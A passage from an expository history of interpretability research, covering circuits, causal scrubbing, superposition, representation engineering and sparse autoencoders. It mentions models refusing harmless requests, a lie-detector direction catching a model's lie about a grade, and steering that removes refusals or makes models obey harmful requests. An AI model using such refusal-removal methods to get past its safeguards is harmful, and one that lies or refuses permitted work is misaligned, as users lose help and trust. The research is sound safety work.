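Averages also hid failures. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* (2024) ran about 9 million sentences through the model and found that it failed for a noticeable share of the names in the original study, including Lisa. Researchers still use IOI partly because the model sometimes fails at it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong.

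Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called IOI perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. The IOI team were more cautious about how far the result generalised. They called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked a task they expected to be able to explain, so their success was weak evidence that researchers could explain a typical behaviour in the same way.

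### Causal scrubbing

In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the IOI team worked, developed a more demanding test. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues pointed out that removing a component is a good test of whether it matters, but not of what information it processes. To test both, they replaced activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

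Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D combines their results, and C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so while the network processes (5, 6, 7), a researcher should be able to replace A's activation with the one it had on (8, 0, 4). C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making random replacements of both kinds throughout the network. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform about as well as before.

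The faithfulness test in the IOI paper replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages but left the circuit unchanged. Causal scrubbing also tests the proposed roles of the components inside a circuit. Another advantage is that it uses replacement activations the network produces on real inputs, whereas an average may never occur in normal use.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis that specified which heads mattered, and what two of them depended on, recovered 88 per cent of the model's performance. When the team added details about a third head, the figure fell to 72 per cent.

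The result for induction heads was more striking, because researchers thought they understood these well. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "urs" later appears again. In the standard account, an earlier head has recorded next to "ley" that the previous token was "urs". The induction head matches the new "urs" to this record and copies "ley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs. The account recovered only 35 per cent, on a scale where 0 means running the induction heads on unrelated text and 100 means the normal model. The team raised this to 86 per cent by letting the heads match several tokens in a row and draw on more of the first layer, which showed that the standard account had left out much of what the heads used.

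Variengien then applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit he had helped to find. It recovered about 50 per cent of the logit difference when he treated the MLPs as black boxes, and 22 per cent when he also specified which paths through them mattered. Both results were so noisy that their standard deviations were larger than the averages. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87 per cent had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. He thought the circuit was still among the best small sets of paths for describing how the model did the task, but that many other paths mattered too.

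Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The percentages are hard to interpret as well. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later admitted in the comments on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew what they meant.

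Even so, Shlegeris considered the negative results the main contribution, and said they led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He now thinks that researchers who use a model's internals should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. He also thinks few others adopted causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that some explanations had passed causal scrubbing, including one of how a toy model does modular arithmetic.

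This counts against Abbott's generational account, in which newcomers lead the revolt, because the people who gave up the goal had built the test. But the scores showed only how incomplete the explanations were, not that another approach worked better. The team still had to judge how much completeness they needed.

### Superposition

Another problem, which circuits researchers had known about from the start, was that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic and found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

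The network sometimes mixes features that it had already separated. One of its later layers contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. They suggested that this saves neurons for more important tasks.

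A small example shows how this can work. The activations of two neurons form a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. But three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2), c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

As with a linear probe, w·h gives a reading of how strongly a feature is present, where w is the feature's direction. If only feature a is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are both present, the readings become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so both features register at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Two neurons can therefore store three features as long as the features rarely occur together, although the first neuron is then active for all three. Larger layers can store many more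 features per neuron, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case, the network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues had chosen the features themselves, so the experiment showed how superposition can arise but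 not how much of it a real language model contains.

The IOI study partly avoided the problem by analyzing whole attention heads instead of features. This made the circuit manageable but left the features inside each head unidentified. Olah and colleagues had proposed either unfolding a trained network into pure features or training networks without polysemantic neurons. Researchers later attempted the unfolding with sparse autoencoders and tried to train more readable networks by setting most weights to zero.

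### Self-repair

Removing a component is informative only if the rest of the network stays the same, and Wang and colleagues found that it may not. When the team knocked out all three name movers, which had seemed to produce most of the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. The team called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the knockout, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, and one had seemed to copy the subject instead.

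Wang and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported something similar for whole layers of attention heads. When the researchers removed one layer, a later one appeared to take over its function. A component's direct effect on the output was therefore much less closely related to the damage from removing it than they had expected. This means a researcher could greatly underestimate the importance of the name movers by only removing components, or overlook their backups by only measuring direct effects.

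### What researchers expected from the bottom-up route

In 2022 many researchers saw these problems as work still to be done. Wang and colleagues took their results as evidence that people could come to understand large models mechanistically. They compared GPT-2 small to the model organisms of biology, which researchers study to learn things that also hold for other species.

Redwood Research hoped that a standard test would let large teams check explanations quickly, perhaps just before a company deployed a transformative AI system. Some of the uses it had in mind did not require anyone to understand the explanations. For example, an algorithm might compare why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions, and use the difference to detect that the strong one is being deceptive.

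Researchers at Anthropic had a more ambitious aim. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) collected hopes that he and his colleagues had expressed in earlier papers. He wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie", which ordinary testing cannot establish because it covers only the situations that testers try. A complete list of a model's features might, in some sense, cover everything the model could do. To get one, researchers would have to solve superposition and find a way to analyse models with millions of neurons. Olah hoped that features would turn out to form families and larger structures, much as cells form organs, so that people would not have to study each one separately. He warned that the plan had a significant chance of failing.

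Olah admitted that it was strange to start with the smallest parts when the important questions were about the whole model, but argued that researchers who start with a concept can easily find misleading evidence for it. For instance, a probe may detect dog heads in a layer of an image classifier that represents only snouts, eyes and fur, because these together predict a dog's head very accurately.

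## 2023–2025: Representation engineering and the top-down alternative

Despite Olah's warning about misleading evidence, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, started with concepts that matter for safety, such as honesty and power-seeking, and looked for the pattern of activations that a whole language model uses to represent each one. They called this approach top-down and contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which they described as an attempt to completely reverse-engineer networks in terms of neurons and circuits.

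Zou and colleagues complained that finding circuits took a lot of manual work. They also doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This self-repair, which Wang and colleagues had already traced to individual heads in GPT-2 small, makes circuits harder to find but does not show that they are absent.

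Mechanistic researchers hoped to make networks safer once they understood them well enough. Zou and colleagues also argued that working with representations could already achieve much of this.

### Two views of the brain

Zou and colleagues borrowed their contrast from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who studied reflexes, explains thought by tracing signals from neuron to neuron. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space and explains thought by how that point moves.

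Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to decide which way most of them are going. A Sherringtonian would trace the signal from neurons that respond to motion to neurons that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian would record many neurons at once and plot their activity as a path, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the monkey's choice.

According to Zou and colleagues, the Sherringtonian view had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with more complex ones, and mechanistic interpretability was its counterpart in AI. They wrote that the Hopfieldian view had no counterpart yet. This is hard to reconcile with their own literature review, which includes word vectors from 2013 that encoded meanings as directions and later studies that found concepts represented as directions inside image classifiers. They acknowledged that they were building on this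 work, and they added a general programme, a name and better methods.

Neuroscientists had not settled the matter either. In August 2023 several of them, including the two whose account Zou and colleagues relied on, spoke at the CCN conference workshop *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023). They asked whether to merge the two views, fold the Sherringtonian view into the Hopfieldian one, or keep both. One difficulty was that Hopfieldians had not yet incorporated the circuits that produce representational spaces. The analogy with the brain was therefore a reason to try the top-down approach, but not evidence that it would work better.

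### From contrasting prompts to a direction

The basic method has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. For honesty, a pair might contain the same statement, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save its activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. Calculate a direction that separates the two groups of activations.
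4. Read the concept in new text by measuring how far the activations lie along this direction.
5. Steer the model by adding the direction to its activations or subtracting it.

Zou and colleagues typically needed only 5 to 128 examples.

To see how the calculation works, take a layer with two neurons. Two honest prompts produce the activations (4, 1) and (5, 4), and their dishonest partners produce (1, 1) and (2, 2). The honest mean is (4.5, 2.5) and the dishonest mean is (1.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is

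v = (4.5, 2.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (3, 1)

To read honesty from an activation h, the researcher calculates v·h. The honest prompts score 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 and 3 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 19, while the dishonest ones score 4 and 8. A threshold of 11, halfway between the two groups' average scores, separates them. To steer the model away from dishonesty, the researcher adds v to an activation such as (2, 2), which gives (5, 3), with a score of 18.

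Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA) instead, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the differences within pairs, to cancel out whatever the two prompts shared, such as their topic. In the example these differences are (3, 0) and (3, 2). For concepts like honesty, they reversed the sign of every other difference, which here gives (3, 0) and (−3, −2). Subtracting the mean, (0, −1), leaves (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both points lie on the line through v, so PCA finds the same direction as the difference of means. With more than two pairs, the two methods can give different directions.

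### Experiments on truthfulness and honesty

For their main test, Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave a multiple-choice version to three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. The first baseline was the standard scoring method, which checks whether the model assigns the true answer the highest probability. For the second baseline, they asked the model how truthful each answer was. Then they read a truthfulness direction from the model's activations, using three small sets of examples to find it.

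| Model size (billions of weights) | Standard scoring | Asking the model | Reading the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Reading the direction always beat standard scoring, but its advantage over asking the model was smaller, especially in the larger models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, one of the three directions did slightly worse than asking. For the largest model, asking closed about three quarters of the gap between standard scoring and the best direction.

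Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knowingly gave answers that conflicted with their internal concept of truth, and were in that sense dishonest. The scores support a weaker conclusion, that the activations carry information about truth that standard scoring misses. A model may assign high probability to a misconception just because people often repeat it.

The researchers also used steering to raise the standard score. Telling the model to be more truthful did not help, but adding a fixed direction took the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent. A contrast vector raised the score to 54.0 per cent. The researchers computed this vector by running the same input with a truthful and an untruthful instruction and taking the difference between the activations, so the direction suits that particular input. This requires more than three times as much computation.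 Training a few extra weights to imitate the effect reached 47.5 per cent and avoided nearly all of the extra computation.

TruthfulQA measures whether answers are correct, but an honest speaker can be wrong. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for a separate honesty direction, using prompts that told a model to be honest or dishonest. The direction classified more than 90 per cent of new examples correctly. They used it as a lie detector, which responded when a model playing a student with a D− told the teacher it had received a B+. The detector also responded to passages in which the model only considered the consequences of lying. When the researchers subtracted the direction, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain said it was in the United States. The lie-detector and Mount Everest examples were individual demonstrations, and the team left a full evaluation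 of the detector to later work.

An experiment on memorised text had better controls. Zou and colleagues used the opening lines of famous books to find a direction for memorisation in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Subtracting this direction cut the share of well-known quotations that the model completed word for word from 89.3 to 37.9 per cent, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events hardly changed, from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent. When they shuffled the numbers in the direction at random, the model still completed 87.4 per cent of the quotations, so merely disturbing the network did not account for the drop.

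### Inference-time intervention

Four months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had steered models towards truthful answers by a more selective route. They trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 per cent. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one while the model wrote its answer:

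h′ = h + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Li and colleagues looked for a concept, as in representation engineering, but intervened on attention heads, the kind of component Wang and colleagues had studied in their circuit.

A model can avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment" to everything, and stronger steering produced more such answers. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

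| Method on LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the same questions | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Example answers and intervention | 51.4% |

Every method in the comparison used 5 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions. Example answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and combining the two worked slightly better still. The intervention hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy, which rose from 25.7 to 25.9 per cent. The gain was larger on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose truthfulness score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent, though in that test the researchers could use more of the questions to find the directions.

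The directions also partly carried over to other tests. Without further tuning, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on a broad exam of academic subjects. Li and colleagues said they did not claim to understand mechanistically what the intervention did inside the model.

### The refusal direction

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and both camps have helped explain how. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse even harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

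For representation engineers, this result was a strong example of their approach, because a pattern across the whole network controlled a behaviour that matters for safety. But the team included Nanda, and they credited both mechanistic interpretability and steering as inspirations. Their interventions showed that the direction had a causal role, which meets the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". They also took a first look at how some attacks on chat models interfere with the direction. A researcher who wants a full circuit would still ask how earlier layers compute the direction and how later layers turn it into a written refusal.

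*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and similar categories had similar directions. Yet steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more of what the model should refuse and refusing more harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared across categories, with other features that are specific to a category and affect how the model words its refusal.

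### The argument from complex systems

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei called for more mechanistic work, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued for putting less money and effort into it. Their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, appeared on the website AI Frontiers. Hendrycks co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, so he was also defending his own approach.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that researchers should study AI models from the top down, as they would other complex systems. In such systems, huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections, and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution.

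They also argued that a short explanation of a large model is probably impossible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, often unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

Lastly, Hendrycks and Hiscott cited examples from past research. In one from 2021, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences. In another, from 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. The components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

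The argument about length is persuasive against the hope of a brief, complete explanation, but it also applies to representation engineering. A direction for honesty reduces a complicated behaviour to one list of numbers, and there is no reason to expect it to preserve unusual cases better than a circuit does. The comparison with other sciences does not favour only one level either, since biologists study molecules as well as whole animals. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replied to sceptics of interpretability in general that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems.

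Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize mechanistic interpretability, but the failures they list also include saliency maps, which Olah had coined the word "mechanistic" to exclude. The label is clearly indexical here, since its scope depends on who uses it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott saw saliency maps and circuits as part of the same unsuccessful tradition.

Their remaining examples show that mechanistic methods were slow and often incomplete, but this is not evidence that directions do better. In the AI Frontiers essay's closest result to a common test of the two approaches, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks held his view well before that result. He wrote that he had been pointing out the limits of interpretability for years, and the 2023 paper, like the essay, cited the physicist Murray Gell-Mann for the idea of studying complex systems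 at a higher level.

Potts conceded to the critics that he could not name a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause. This criticism applies to all interpretability research, including representation engineering.

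### Confounds and the limits of control

The most direct objection to the top-down method is that a direction may represent something other than its label. In the two-neuron example, suppose the first neuron tracks honesty, the second tracks politeness, and the honest answers happened to be more polite. The direction (3, 1) mixes the two. A very polite lie with activations (1, 9) scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 12, which is above the threshold of 11, so the detector classifies it as honest. Adding more pairs with the same flaw would not help. Steering would not reveal the problem either, because adding (3, 1) makes the model both more honest and more polite.

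Zou and colleagues had a similar problem with their detector for immorality, which responded to the words "use the gun" even in harmless passages, perhaps because the phrase so often occurs in violent ones. In another experiment, adding a direction for happiness raised the share of harmful requests that a chat model obeyed from 0 to 100 per cent. They compared this to people being more compliant in a good mood, but did not trace how the direction caused it. The direction may also have represented something besides happiness, such as general agreeableness.

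Harmfulness and refusal are easy to confuse because chat models usually refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues had early evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Their harmfulness direction still identified harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time under attacks that got the model to comply. *Minionese* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues later separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal and showed that the two have different causal effects. It also cites Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that many directions can control refusal.

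Even when a direction has no confounds, it is debatable whether controlling a behaviour with it amounts to explaining that behaviour. It does on the pragmatic view of explanation that Abbott describes, but mechanistic researchers usually want more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as uncovering the causal mechanisms by which networks work. Steering gives researchers the kind of control that a thermostat gives someone who doesn't know how the heating works. That may be enough for many purposes, but it gives researchers little basis for predicting when the control will fail.

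### How reliable probes and steering are

A direction that accurately reads a concept may have little effect on a model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, produced the direction that read the concept most accurately, but adding or subtracting it barely changed the model's behaviour. Another direction did well at both reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model had not depended on it. The difference of means performed best across the reading, steering and removal tests.

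Li and colleagues found the same thing with truthfulness. In a test that used more of the questions than their main comparison, steering along the probes' directions raised the combined score from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3. Steering along a random direction raised it to 31.2.

More recent work has not removed these problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, notes that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables and need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts. Steering has also become harder to interpret. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that distinct directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, so steering successfully with one direction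 does not show that it is the one the model normally uses, or the only one that works. A researcher who wants to detect a concept, control it and claim that the model relies on it therefore needs a separate test for each.

### How deep the disagreement went

The two camps had similar views of how networks represent concepts. Olah and colleagues had claimed in 2020 that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and Zou and colleagues also looked for concepts as directions. Researchers at Anthropic had studied superposition to rescue the bottom-up approach, but superposition was also a reason not to treat single neurons as the basic units. Zou and colleagues cited that work when they argued that neural representations are spread over many neurons.

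Researchers also disagreed about whether representation engineering lay outside mechanistic interpretability. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* kept the original contrast between taking a network apart and studying activity across many neurons. Sharkey and colleagues instead included the work of Zou's team in mechanistic interpretability, then divided the field into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components and try to identify each one's role, while in concept-based interpretability they start with a role and look for the components that fill it. The distinction Zou's team had drawn between their work and mechanistic interpretability thus reappeared within the field, as Abbott's theory would predict, although Sharkey and colleagues presented it as a choice of methods rather than a conflict.

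Researchers still disagreed about where to look first. Those who start with a concept can find only what they think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because networks may use concepts that people do not have. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might do this by carrying digits. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood the method only after reverse engineering the network.

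## 2023–2025: Sparse autoencoders and their tests against simpler methods

To reverse-engineer a language model without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers need a list of the features it uses. These features are hard to identify because the model stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. From 2023, many researchers tried to recover them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. In early 2025, three teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly performed better.

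### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a language model, which itself stays unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers, f, and its decoder uses f to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is called a latent, and most latents are zero on any one token. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. To get h′, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, adds up the results, and adds a constant. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent need not match any feature the model uses.

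Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the latents, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The decoder's directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

Suppose the decoder has three overlapping directions, a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2) and c = (−1/2, −√3/2), and adds no constant. If h = (3, 0), latents of 3, 0 and 0 rebuild it exactly, but latents of 4, 1 and 1 do too, because b + c = (−1, 0). The penalty is 3λ for the first solution and 6λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active latent.

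The penalty also distorts the result. With λ = 1 and only the first latent active, the loss is (3 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 2.5 rather than 3. A feature with a strength below 0.5 would vanish, because any positive activation would increase the loss. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents.

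Sparse autoencoders learn latents without labels. To label a latent, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the latent and some that do not, and ask what the activating texts have in common. The model then predicts how strongly the latent will respond to new texts, and the correlation between these predictions and the actual responses measures how interpretable the latent is. Labels can still be wrong, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), where a latent labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian concepts almost perfectly.

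Once a latent has a label, researchers can use its encoder weights to detect the concept and its decoder direction as a steering vector.

### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, the first of two influential studies, in October 2023. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. Some latents responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences or to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A human rater found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept about 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provided.

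In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held that latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They also found latents related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code.

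The largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet still fell far short of the complete list of features that Olah had hoped for. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

It was also hard to tell whether newer SAEs were better, because nobody had a list of the model's true features to check them against. Researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned little from such scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but the team did not know what a lower, non-zero error meant for any practical use. Kantamneni and colleagues proposed a different standard, reasoning that if SAEs improve understanding, they should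 help with some real task that is hard to fake.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs could detect and steer towards given concepts. It used 500 concepts for each task, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on its open Gemma 2 models. The tested models had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

For detection, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from those that did not. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model graded the concept's presence, the answer's relevance and the answer's fluency, each from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues combined the grades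 with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. Methods that needed labelled examples received 144 per concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
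| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Even a method that counted words detected concepts far better than the SAE latents whose labels matched those concepts. The labels caused much of the problem, since using labelled examples to choose the latents raised the SAEs' score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels tended to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the latents chosen with labelled examples did not steer any better, so labels that fit the text more closely would not necessarily have improved steering.

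The top-down approach did not win outright either. The PCA method, from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering, steered worse than the SAEs did. However, Wu and colleagues did not test its strongest version, because they paired its examples at random instead of using matched prompts that differ only in the concept. Difference of means beat the SAEs on both tasks but was far behind prompting at steering. Wu and colleagues had an interest in a benchmark that favoured their own method, but the clearest result was the success of prompting, which was not their method.

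### Probes on 113 datasets

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs only on detection, but across 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. The researchers used the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers found the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier on those. They expected this to help most when training data were poor. With only a few examples, an ordinary probe can fit accidental patterns in its thousands of input values, while a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

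A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score can make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether SAE probes would improve a toolkit that already contained five standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered average test performance.

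SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain even when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the training labels. They also often did worse than logistic regression, the standard linear probe, when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it represented something narrower than its label suggested.

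Some apparent advantages of SAE probes disappeared when the baselines improved. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value in the prompt, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baseline a comparable advantage by training a probe that learned how much weight to give each token, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

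Latents also helped the team spot errors in their data. One seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset, including many labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000, which suggested that the latent was often right. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But researchers could also use logistic regression to find the bad labels, so SAEs were not necessary for the discovery.

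The same researchers had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, they called the new results "substantially more negative". They did not reject SAEs altogether, and noted that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

### Detecting harmful intent

A Google DeepMind team published a third set of results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful user requests, including disguised ones. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. But the team had built Gemma Scope, so it had good reason to hope that SAEs would succeed.

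The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. For the final test, they used new datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless. They predicted that SAE probes would handle this change better than ordinary probes, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

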